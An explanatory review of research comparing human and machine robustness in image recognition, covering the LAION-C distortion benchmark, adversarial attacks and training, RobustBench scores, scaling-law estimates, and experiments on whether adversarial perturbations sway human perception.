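Each distortion comes in five strengths. The team set the strongest level so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer could do no better than guess. (A vision transformer splits a picture into patches and computes how each patch relates to the others.) They applied every distortion at every strength to 273 photographs from each of 16 broad categories, such as bird, chair and tool, producing 131,040 test images.

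Nineteen students took the test in a darkened room. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, more than ten times as long as the 200 milliseconds in the experiments behind *Beyond accuracy*, and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Their practice images had different distortions from the test images, and they could earn a small bonus for high accuracy. Each student judged 600 images, making 11,400 trials in total. Half of each student's images had one distortion and the other half had another, so about six students saw each distortion.

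The team tested 58 vision models and published results for each distortion for 16 of them. They also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google that accept images and text, on a sample of 48,000 images. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five distortion strengths. Random guessing would give about 6%.

| Distortion | Best of 16 vision models | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Best person | Average person |
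|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Glitched | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Vertical Lines | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 98.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric Shapes | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 35.7 | 29.1 |

On the Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines distortions, the best model and the best person are within five points of each other. People beat every model at the highest strength of Vertical Lines. On the other three distortions, the best model leads by 18 points (Stickers), 35 points (Luminance Checkerboard) and 41 points (Geometric Shapes).

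Comparing the best model with the best person leaves out most models and most people, and the best of each changes from row to row. It is simpler to compare one model with the average person. EVA-G, a very large vision transformer trained partly by filling in hidden areas of pictures, averaged 67.5% over the six distortions, while the average person scored 47.0%. EVA-G led by less than three points on Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, and by 38 points on the other three. A different choice of distortions could therefore have produced a near tie.

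Older and smaller networks did much worse. ResNet-50 averaged 19.9%, and nine of the 16 models scored below the average person. Some models' scores also varied widely across types of damage. BEiT-v2-L, another vision transformer trained on partly hidden pictures, scored 70.2% on Luminance Checkerboard, well above any person, but only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes, where the average person scored 34.3%. Li and colleagues suggest that training on partly hidden pictures may explain why models do so well when objects are covered. BEiT-v2-L's score on Stickers (43.8%) fits that suggestion, but its score on Geometric Shapes does not.

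The background may also explain part of the large leads. At the highest strength, the stickers hide nearly all of the object, yet some models still name it. Li and colleagues think these models use the background that remains visible. A strip of water, for instance, makes "boat" or "fish" a good guess. Such a guess can count as correct even if the model hasn't recognised the object itself.

GPT-4o beat the average person on four of the six distortions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on three. Both models date from 2024 and have since been replaced, so these scores are a poor guide to current multimodal models, but their mistakes are still informative. When shown a mosaic of a piece of fruit, GPT-4o answered "butterfly" and explained that many of the small pictures contained butterflies. On Stickers, too, both models tended to name what was on the stickers and miss the picture underneath.

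### Could anyone have solved the images?

Low scores would mean little if the distortions had erased the objects. To check, Li and colleagues took a large vision transformer trained on two billion web images and trained it further on more than 336,000 distorted pictures, none of them from the test set. The model's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic, from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines, and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers. Its accuracy on undistorted pictures barely changed.

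Most of the images therefore contain enough information to identify the category. The strongest Mosaic pictures may be an exception, since the retrained model named only 47.7% of them. The check doesn't show that people could use the same information, and Li and colleagues think the retrained model probably relied on patterns that people wouldn't use. It also repeats the 2018 finding that a network trained on a particular distortion can far outperform people on it.

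### Do the better networks make human errors?

Higher accuracy on LAION-C did not consistently come with human-like errors. Li and colleagues report error consistency between models and people of 0 to 0.4 (their chart's caption gives 0.15 to 0.45). Earlier researchers found about the same range for older models on other images, and Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

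The low values are weaker evidence than they seem. Only one person judged each image, so we don't know how consistent people are with one another on these distortions, and a κ of 0.4 might be far below the human figure or close to it. The large gaps in accuracy between models and people also limit how high κ can be. On Luminance Checkerboard, a model that is right 98.6% of the time and a person who is right 53.1% cannot have a κ above about 0.03. Where models are far more accurate than people, κ can't show whether the two see in a similar way.

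### Grading damage by how hard people find it

For the human baseline, Xu and colleagues reanalyse the 2021 data, in which several people judged the same pictures. Their main concern is that the strengths of different distortions have no common scale, so the third level of blur may be far harder to see through than the third level of noise. ImageNet-C's scoring addresses this by dividing a model's errors by AlexNet's, but Xu and colleagues object that this replaces one arbitrary reference with another, and they use human accuracy as the scale instead.

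They begin by converting each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values near 100%. The OOD score for a distortion at a given strength is then

Δ = (mean logit on distorted pictures − mean logit on undistorted pictures) / standard deviation on undistorted pictures.

On undistorted pictures, the mean logit was 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, and the standard deviation was 0.28. If everyone were 80% accurate on some distortion, their logit would be 1.39 and the OOD score would be (1.39 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −2.7. If everyone were 50% accurate, the OOD score would be about −7.6. Moderate blur and a filter that leaves only fine detail have similar scores, even though the resulting images look nothing alike.

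Xu and colleagues calculated this score for 65 combinations of distortion and strength, then used statistical clustering to sort the scores into four groups, or difficulty regimes. They then compared three families of model to see which made the most human-like errors in each regime. The 31 models included convolutional networks, which pass small filters across the picture; vision transformers; and vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text.

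| Regime | Effect on people | Families closest to people |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Little or none | Not ranked |
| Near-OOD | Moderate loss of accuracy | Vision-language models and convolutional networks, ahead of vision transformers |
| Far-OOD | Larger loss, varying with the distortion | Vision-language models and vision transformers, ahead of convolutional networks |
| Extreme-OOD | People can only guess | Left out of the ranking |

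The paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and vision transformers, but the abstract and detailed results support the order in the table.

For the ranking, Xu and colleagues averaged κ with misclassification agreement, which measures how often two observers give the same wrong answer to pictures they both got wrong, beyond what chance would produce. They then divided the result by the same average for pairs of people. No model came close to the human score. On moderately damaged pictures, vision transformers made the least human-like errors, even though they were often at least as accurate as the other families. On severely blurred or noisy pictures, the κ between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero.

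These results apply to the models tested and don't isolate the effect of their design. All of the convolutional networks and most of the vision transformers learned from ImageNet, while the vision-language models had far larger training sets that included text. Their more human-like errors could therefore come from the amount of data or the text rather than from their design. The team also counted EfficientNet, a convolutional network, among the transformers. Only four people judged each combination of distortion and strength. The significance tests compare sets of models that were all scored against the same few people, so they don't account for the chance that different people would have produced a different ranking of the models.

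In the same data, the models were usually more accurate than people on pictures with little or no damage, but people often did better under heavy blur. Blur is a more ordinary kind of damage than anything in LAION-C, so people still had an advantage over these 31 models on some ordinary damage. However, none of the 31 is among the largest vision models that Li and colleagues tested.

### Where people stayed ahead

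Zimmerli and colleagues conclude from a small experiment that people still outperform machines. They laid a semi-transparent pattern of coloured hexagons over photographs from ten easily distinguished categories. Six people judged 25 pictures at each of four opacities, with no time limit. Five models classified the whole set of pictures, limited to the same ten categories. Opacity runs from 0 to 255, so at 128 the pattern is about half transparent. Scores are the percentage of correct answers.

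| Opacity | 0 | 64 | 96 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 100.0 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 93.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.9 | 89.3 | 52.1 | 26.2 |
| ResNet-50 trained on similar masks | 99.9 | 99.1 | 97.4 | 87.2 |
| ViT-B | 99.7 | 98.2 | 90.0 | 59.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B | 99.3 | 96.3 | 87.4 | 69.1 |
| DINOv2-B | 100.0 | 99.3 | 95.8 | 86.5 |

In Zimmerli and colleagues' study, people clearly beat all five models only at opacity 128, where they scored 93.3% and the best model scored 87.2%. The human score is based on 150 answers, so its margin of error is about four points either way, and the best model falls just outside it. At opacity 64, three of the five models beat the average person, and at 96 the specially trained ResNet-50 did. These results contradict the paper's claim that people were more robust at every opacity.

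The choice of models also matters. On the full ImageNet test, the same mask at opacity 128 made DINOv2-B, a mid-sized member of its family, fail on 60% of the pictures it had named correctly without the mask. The figure was 18% for DINOv2-G, the largest version. DINOv2-G was not compared with people, and it might well have matched or beaten them.

Differences between the tests may explain why people did so well here and so badly on LAION-C's Geometric Shapes. The half-transparent mask leaves the outline of the object visible, whereas the opaque shapes in LAION-C cover most of it. The participants here also had unlimited time and fewer categories to choose from. Most importantly, Zimmerli and colleagues picked this mask because it had fooled some of their models more than the other masks they tried, which makes it closer to a deliberate attack than to a common corruption.

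## How far do machines fall short on changes chosen to fool them?

The best networks now match or beat people on ordinary image damage, but they do much worse when someone computes the damage to fool them. As of April 2026, the most robust model on RobustBench's public CIFAR-10 leaderboard classified 93.7% of clean pictures correctly, but only 73.7% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. A network trained without any defence scores zero under the same attack. The closest estimate for people is about 90%, though it comes from three raters who saw only the pictures that had fooled one network.

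### How the attack works

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel value by the full budget in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and others applied to this problem in 2017, takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

1. Add a small random change to the picture, within the budget.
2. Run the altered picture through the network and compute the gradient of the loss for the correct label.
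3. Move every pixel value a short distance α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If any pixel value is now further than ε from where it started, bring it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

In symbols, each round computes

δₜ = proj( δₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇L) ),

where δ is the total change so far. Bartoldson and colleagues train their networks with a budget of 8 brightness steps, an α of 2, and ten rounds. Take a pixel value of 120, which the attack may move anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 123 and the gradient keeps favouring an increase, it goes to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection cuts to 128. If the gradient later changes sign, the value drops to 126. Ten rounds can move it by up to 20, enough to cross the whole permitted range of 16.

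Recalculating the direction matters because the loss surface is curved. A direction that raises the loss at the original picture may stop doing so a few brightness steps away, but a single large step would keep following it.

PGD can still miss a perturbation that fools the model, so robust accuracy measured with any attack is an upper limit that a better attack could lower.

### Training against the attack

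Adversarial training runs this attack during training and teaches the network to give the right label anyway. The objective is

min over θ of the average, over pictures x with labels y, of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding network parameters θ that keep this worst-case loss low. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so PGD is used to approximate the solution. Throughout training, the trainer updates θ on the attacked pictures, then runs PGD again on the updated network.

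Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues measure computation in forward passes, each of which runs a picture through the network once. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three. With ten rounds of PGD, the attack takes 21, and the update takes six more because the loss they use compares the network's answers on the clean and attacked versions of each picture. The total is 27, about nine times as much as an ordinary step.

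### A standard test

Researchers used to choose the attacks for testing their own defences, and a weak attack makes any defence look good. AutoAttack removes that choice by using a fixed set of four attacks, which *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically and use different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help fool the network. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

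An example in the software guide on Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench* page shows how the choice of attack affects a network's measured robustness. A robust network from 2019 classified 46 of 50 clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Under plain PGD, it classified 29 correctly (58%). AutoAttack's first attack reduced the number to 27 and its second to 26, for a final score of 52%.

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a leaderboard they built around AutoAttack. They report that AutoAttack fooled networks on more images than almost all the robustness evaluations in the original publications did. The leaderboard accepts only defences whose gradients are generally not zero, that involve no randomness, and that don't run an optimisation procedure while classifying. They exclude other defences on the grounds that these often make gradients harder to use without making the network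 much more robust.

### Why strong-looking defences fell

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the network sees it. A tiny change to a pixel value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero, PGD has no direction to follow, and the defence appears to work perfectly. But raising a pixel value by 8, from 110 to 118, changes the rounded value from 96 to 128. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient, then test the result on the real system. This method is called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), and it is a typical adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence.

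AutoAttack is not adaptive, so it can miss such weaknesses. RobustBench also publishes the lowest score anyone has obtained for each model. A recent case is MeanSparse (2024), which suppresses small variations in the internal activations of an adversarially trained network. It seemed to add 1.0 to 2.1 points. The last row of the table comes from the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar test set with 100 categories. All scores are robust accuracy in percent.

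| Network that MeanSparse modified | Without MeanSparse | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under PGD variants plus BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best CIFAR-10 network | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10 network from 2023 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100 network from 2023 | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

In all three cases the stronger attack removed the whole gain and left the modified network slightly below the original.

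Some defences' scores have needed larger corrections. A defence based on differential equations scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% when evaluators added perturbations computed against the network it was built from. That network scores 66.56% on its own. Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when evaluators ran the existing attacks with more restarts, and a related model scored 0.16% under an adaptive evaluation. Some published defences fail even under standard AutoAttack. One from 2020 has 93.79% accuracy on clean pictures and 0.26% under AutoAttack.

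The opposite approach is to prove that no permitted change can alter the answer. The leaderboard includes one small network with such a proof for 32.24% of the test pictures. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two figures. However, it classifies only 44.73% of clean pictures correctly. The stronger networks have no comparable proven lower limit, and the only evidence of their robustness is that attacks have failed so far.

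### The scores

The CIFAR figures below come from RobustBench. The ImageNet figures come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), which lists four robust networks and their scores on a sample of 1,000 pictures. The last column shows the share of a network's correct answers that remain correct under attack, calculated as robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

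| Test and budget | Network | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Correct answers kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Undefended | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Early PGD-trained network (2018) | 87.1 | 44.0 | 51 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best in late 2020 | 91.1 | 65.9 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best in April 2026 | 93.7 | 73.7 | 79 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best on the leaderboard | 75.2 | 42.7 | 57 |
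| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-101 | 71.0 | 42.2 | 59 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-B | 74.7 | 49.7 | 67 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-L | 78.8 | 60.1 | 76 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 79.7 | 62.3 | 78 |

Under attack, the best CIFAR-10 network and Swin-L keep almost the same share of their correct answers, but the attack on Swin-L is limited to changes half as large. Swin-L's 62.3% comes from only 1,000 pictures, so it has a margin of error of about three points either way.

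Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed. Robust accuracy rose by about 22 points between the 2018 network and the RobustBench leader in late 2020, but by only eight points since then. The leader in April 2026 was the network that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024.

These scores apply only to the kind of change the network trained against. According to the software guide, an undefended network scored 74.4% on the heaviest fog in the CIFAR version of the common-corruption test, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. The guide also reports that adversarial training helps on average across all the corruptions. But a network can become much harder to attack and much worse in fog at the same time, so each use of "robust" needs a named threat model.

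### What more computing power would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether CIFAR-10 remains unsolved only because nobody has trained a large enough network on enough pictures. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million pictures. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so they used pictures made by image generators. They compared seven generator settings that produced pictures of different quality. They measured quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures that is zero when the two sets match.

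They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss under attack from its size and its training data. For perfect synthetic pictures (an FID of zero) it is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The fit gave A = 6.69, B = 9.89, α = 0.24, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the training set grow. The third doesn't, so it sets the plateau. The team converts loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their results:

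accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L.

An infinitely large network trained on unlimited perfect data is predicted to reach at most 89.8% accuracy, when L is at its minimum of 0.48.

Lower-quality pictures raise the floor, E. With one of the team's best generators (FID 1.76), E rises to 0.56, and the same conversion gives a plateau of about 84%. Extra computing power can't close the six-point gap to 90%, so closing it would require better image generators.

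The fit predicted the losses of networks trained with two generators the team had left out when fitting it. It also implied that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59%, against 70.69% for the earlier one with 267 million. The 73.71% record came from a network with 366 million parameters that processed 500 million pictures during training.

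Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance at sorting adversarially changed 32-by-32-pixel images into ten categories would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect training pictures. That is roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024, and several hundred million times the computing used for their best network. Under the fitted formulas, this much computing corresponds to a network with trillions of parameters, trained on tens of trillions of pictures. The estimate assumes that training methods stay as they are, so it is better evidence that current methods are inefficient than that the goal is out of reach.

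The plateau is also extrapolated from networks that scored below 75%, and its exact height depends on the formula. The team fitted a second formula in which poor data causes overfitting sooner. For perfect data, that formula has a floor of 0.52, which converts to a plateau of about 87%.

### The 2,629 pictures that fooled the best network

A plateau below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong, or that some attacked pictures no longer have a right answer. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test pictures (out of 10,000) that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research group labelled the attacked and clean versions of every picture, in batches of 100 over several days. They chose among the ten categories and marked their confidence as low or high. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked pictures, with similar instructions.

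The three people were right on about 64% of the attacked pictures. Their accuracy was 25% lower than on the clean versions, and each person's fell by at least 21%.

The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters named it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. The confidence requirement guards against lucky guesses, which are common with only ten options. Of the pictures, 1,902 were valid and 727 no longer fitted their label. In 39% of the invalid ones, the network and most raters gave the same wrong answer. For example, the attack had made a horse look like a dog. The other invalid pictures showed no clear object.

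The human figure of 90.46% combines these answers with an assumption. The network had named 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, and the team didn't show those to anyone. They assumed that people would get them all right, added the average number that the three people got right among the other 2,629 (about 1,675), and divided by 10,000:

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 ≈ 90.46%.

This number is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. The assumption is generous, because people make some mistakes on CIFAR-10 even without an attack. The pictures were also designed to fool the network. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that the figure doesn't show how well people would do against an attack designed to fool them, so it isn't a robust accuracy in the sense used for networks.

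The attack did not cause all of the human errors either. From the 25% drop, people's accuracy on the clean versions must have been between 85% and 89%, depending on whether the drop is relative or in percentage points. They would have missed 300 to 400 of the 2,629 pictures anyway, which accounts for three or four of the 9.5 percentage points they lost. The network had failed on these pictures, so they probably included many that are hard to make out at this size. The count of 727 is also consistent with this, since it is 7.3% of the test set, while the paper gives the share of invalid pictures as "roughly 10%".

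The three raters came from one research group, knew the categories well and knew that someone had tampered with the pictures, so their results can't establish how the general population would do. A handful of clear cases is still enough to show that the standard benchmark contains pictures whose official label is wrong to a human eye. The closeness of 90.46% to the predicted plateau of 90% is much weaker evidence. Either number could easily move by a few points, and the set of invalid pictures depends on which network was attacked. A more robust network would fail on different pictures, and AutoAttack might have to alter more of them beyond recognition to make it fail.

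### Why 100% is the wrong target

A network that saw exactly as people do would lose points on the invalid pictures. The best network scores 26 points below 100% and about 17 points below the human estimate of 90.46%. If that estimate is roughly right, more than a third of the apparent gap comes from the test rather than the network.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid pictures from the benchmark. On the remaining 9,273, where people can still see the original object, their network scores 79.49% and people an estimated 96.46%. The human score rises partly because the team removed pictures on which people had done badly. But the difference is again about 17 points, so the choice of method hardly affects it.

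The same problem may affect training. The team shows an image of a horse that could pass for either a dog or a horse after the ten-round attack used in training. A network trained to label this image a horse learns a label that a person might dispute. It is unknown how often this happens or whether it lowers the plateau.

Such pictures may not be common in every robustness test. Attacks on undefended networks usually succeed with changes that leave the object clearly visible, and the ImageNet test allows changes only half as large, on far more detailed pictures. Nobody has made an equivalent count for ImageNet, so there is no human ceiling to compare with Swin-L's 62.3%.

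### Do larger training sets help?

Larger networks and more training data help a good deal if the network trains on attacked pictures throughout. Wang and colleagues used this method, called adversarial training, on a vision transformer with about a billion parameters and more than a billion captioned web images. Earlier work had stopped at around 200 million parameters. On a test sample of 5,000 ImageNet pictures, the network classified 71.0% correctly under L∞ attacks of up to 4/255, which was 11.4 points above the previous record on the same test. It also set records under L1 and L2 attacks, although it had trained only against L∞ changes.

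They kept the computation manageable by doing most of the training with a one-step attack on small pictures, 112 pixels wide, then switching to a three-step attack at 224 pixels for a short final stage. In a trial with a smaller network, using small pictures cut the main stage's computation by three-quarters, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy (measured with PGD) by 2.0 points. Without the final stage, robust accuracy was 39.3% instead of 52.5%. It is unclear from the 71.0% result how much of the gain comes from the extra pictures, because the network grew along with the data.

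Much less is known about whether extra data helps without adversarial training. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attack success rate, which is the share of correctly named pictures that a model gets wrong after the change, fell by only 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data. By their formula, the rate falls from about 36% with the smallest training set to 23% with the largest. It fell by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. Larger models tend to have larger training sets (the correlation was 0.59), so part of the small benefit credited to data may be due to model size.

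How the training data was selected also mattered. The most resistant model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a curated dataset and had an attack success rate of 10.3%. Two models from another family nearly matched it, but they were trained on about 155 times as many images.

These results concern a different threat model from AutoAttack's. The attacker made visible changes with no limit on size, such as coloured masks, pasted objects, fog and artistic restyling, and used no information from inside the model. Several of these changes are closer to common corruptions than to attacks. A model that handles all of them well could still score near zero against PGD, as the undefended CIFAR-10 network does despite its high accuracy on unaltered images.

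### Multimodal models

Models that learn from text as well as pictures had no large advantage in these tests. Zimmerli and colleagues report average attack success rates of 27.9% for models trained to match pictures with captions, 28.4% for models trained on pictures without labels, and 34.3% for models trained on labelled pictures.

GPT-4, the fourth rater in the CIFAR-10 study, correctly labeled 44.1% of the 2,629 attacked pictures, compared with about 64% for the people. In a preliminary trial, a prompt warning that some pictures might have been tampered with raised its score by about 5%. Bartoldson and colleagues computed the perturbations against their own network, but perturbations often carry over from one model to another, so the attack may have caused some of GPT-4's errors. GPT-4 didn't label the clean versions, however, so the effect of the attack can't be separated from the difficulty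 of tiny, blurry pictures. The test is also poor evidence about current systems because it used an early version of GPT-4 with image input.

A fair comparison with the networks on the leaderboard would need an attack computed against the multimodal model itself. Bailey and others computed such attacks in 2023, using adversarial images to control what multimodal models produce. Bartoldson and colleagues cite that work as a reason to doubt that large general-purpose models can be made robust with an acceptable amount of computing, since robustness on tiny pictures in ten categories already takes so much.

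## Are people affected by changes made to fool machines?

Changes computed to fool a network can influence people too, though usually far less than they influence other networks. In one experiment, people chose the attacker's category on 52% of trials, when guessing would give 50%. In another, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original object. The two experiments differed in the networks attacked, the size of the changes and the question people were asked.

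Nobody can compute a person's gradients, so all of these experiments rely on transfer. The experimenters compute a perturbation against a model and then test whether it also works on people.

### Brief glimpses

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed their perturbations to transfer from networks to people. They computed each perturbation against ten ImageNet networks at once, because a change that fools many models is more likely to fool another. In front of each network they put a "retinal layer", which blurs the picture increasingly towards its edges, as the eye does. Without this layer, the attack could depend on fine detail that a person looking at the centre can't see. The attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time against two networks outside the ten.

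Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of high-contrast random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Other sessions used spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. With so little time, people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a small effect on accuracy can show up. The brain also has little time to use its feedback connections, which these networks lack.

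An attack could cause errors just by making a picture messier. To control for this, the team turned some perturbations upside down before adding them, which kept the pixel changes the same size but stopped them lining up with the object. These flipped perturbations changed the two test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images. In another condition, neither available answer was correct. People might see an aeroplane, altered towards "dog", and have to answer "cat" or "dog". Messiness alone wouldn't favour "dog", yet people chose the attacker's category more than half the time with all three pairs of categories. Each pixel could change by up to 40 brightness steps in this condition and 32 in the others.

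When the right answer was available, people made more errors on attacked pictures than on clean or flipped ones, though not everyone did. The supplement to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* counts the participants who were less accurate on attacked pictures:

| Categories | People tested | Worse than on clean pictures | Worse than on flipped perturbations |
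|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives the size of the effect. Its opening experiment has the same design and numbers of participants, so it probably reports the same data. The average error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher for attacked pictures than for flipped ones (95% confidence interval), a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

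A budget of 32 is eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, convert it to an L2 norm of 48.7. They point out that anything above about 20 lets an attacker fool people by pasting in a picture of something else. Elsayed and colleagues address this kind of worry by arguing that the perturbation hasn't changed what the picture shows, because people with unlimited time generally still name the original object. When Veerabadran and colleagues later gave 50 people unlimited time with the cat and dog pictures, the error rate was 13.5% for attacked pictures and 8.9% for the controls. Most answers were right, but some of the effect remained, and the team accepts that the perturbations may have partly obscured the features that distinguish the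 two animals.

### Choosing between two altered copies

For their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps and removed the time limit. People recruited online saw two altered copies of the same photograph and chose one. About 390 people took part in each experiment.

In one version, both copies showed, say, a cat. The team altered one to make networks more confident that it was a cat and the other to make them less confident, then asked people which looked more like a cat. People could answer correctly if the attack had merely sharpened one copy and blurred the other. In another version, the photograph showed something else, and the team altered one copy towards "cat" and gave the other the same perturbation, mirrored left to right.

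The most convincing version of the experiment used the same pair of altered images for two questions. For example, one copy of a photograph of an omelette was altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials, people had to choose the more cat-like copy, and in others the more truck-like one. Someone who always picked the sharper or less distorted copy would be right on one question and wrong on the other, averaging 50%.

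In all three versions, people chose the networks' favoured copy more often than chance. Averaged over the budgets, they chose it 53% to 55% of the time with the two cats and 55% to 57% of the time in each of the other versions (95% confidence intervals). The bias grew with the budget but was already reliable at two brightness steps, where people in the cat-or-truck version chose the favoured copy 52% of the time.

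The team also looked for more mundane explanations. People found the attacked copy more distorted than the mirrored one, but a further test indicated that they weren't choosing on that basis. They were no more sensitive to conspicuous perturbations, such as texture added to a plain sky, than to less visible ones. When the team shuffled the data, the effect disappeared.

### A bias is not a wrong name

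Asking people to choose between two copies of a picture can reveal an influence far too weak to change what they call it. Suppose both copies of the omelette photograph give a viewer 100 units of evidence for "omelette", but one gives 2 units for "cat" and the other gives 1. A viewer asked to name either copy will say "omelette". When asked which copy is more cat-like, the viewer can use only the difference in evidence for "cat", because the evidence for "omelette" is the same in both. With some random variation from trial to trial, the viewer will choose the predicted copy, the one with 2 units, slightly more than half the time.

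*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. A score of 52% is consistent with this, since people would get that score if they picked up the signal on 4% of trials and guessed on the rest. One person would need to make about 2,400 choices before a score of 52% fell outside the range expected from guessing, so the bias is detectable only because there were many participants.

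On the same test, a network chose the predicted copy 85.3% of the time, equivalent to detecting the signal on about 71% of trials. The perturbations had been computed against other networks, so this was a transfer attack for the machine as well. People made few errors when classifying single attacked pictures, even with a perturbation budget of 16.

Harding, Rajivan and colleagues, in *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, asked people to name handwritten digits with no time limit and no list of options. They tested two attacks, with 300 participants for each. When the attack changed a small number of selected pixels, people named 94.2% of the digits correctly, compared with 96.8% of unaltered ones. With the fast gradient sign method, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.7%. This second drop is substantial, but the team had picked the most heavily altered digits, with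 an average change per pixel of more than a third of the full brightness range. The study had no control with flipped or random perturbations, so we can't tell whether the attack caused more errors than any noise of this strength would.

People also noticed the changes. With the attack on selected pixels, people rated digits as less similar to the originals the more the attack had changed them. However, the amount of change did not significantly predict whether they named the digit correctly.

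### When the attacked network is itself robust

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) produced much larger effects by changing the network they attacked. They used PGD to attack four versions of ResNet-50, one trained normally and three trained adversarially at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine kinds of animal, including dog, turtle and crab.

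The main results are for perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 30. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image, a norm of 30 changes each pixel value by about 20 brightness steps. Gaziv and colleagues call this small because random noise of the same size makes little difference to people. People's error rate was 11.6% without noise and 13.4% with it, according to the supplement to the conference version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (2023). The L2 distance between two unrelated photographs is typically about 130.

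At a budget of 30:

- Perturbations computed on the ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers.
- With perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal.
- When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time. Guessing would give 11%.
- Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, within the same budget, did not make people choose it.

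The targeted attack also worked on photographs from the internet and social media (55%) and on pictures of random noise (70%). Training at a budget of 1 produced weaker effects on people. Training at a budget of 10 also produced weaker effects when the goal was to disrupt the original category.

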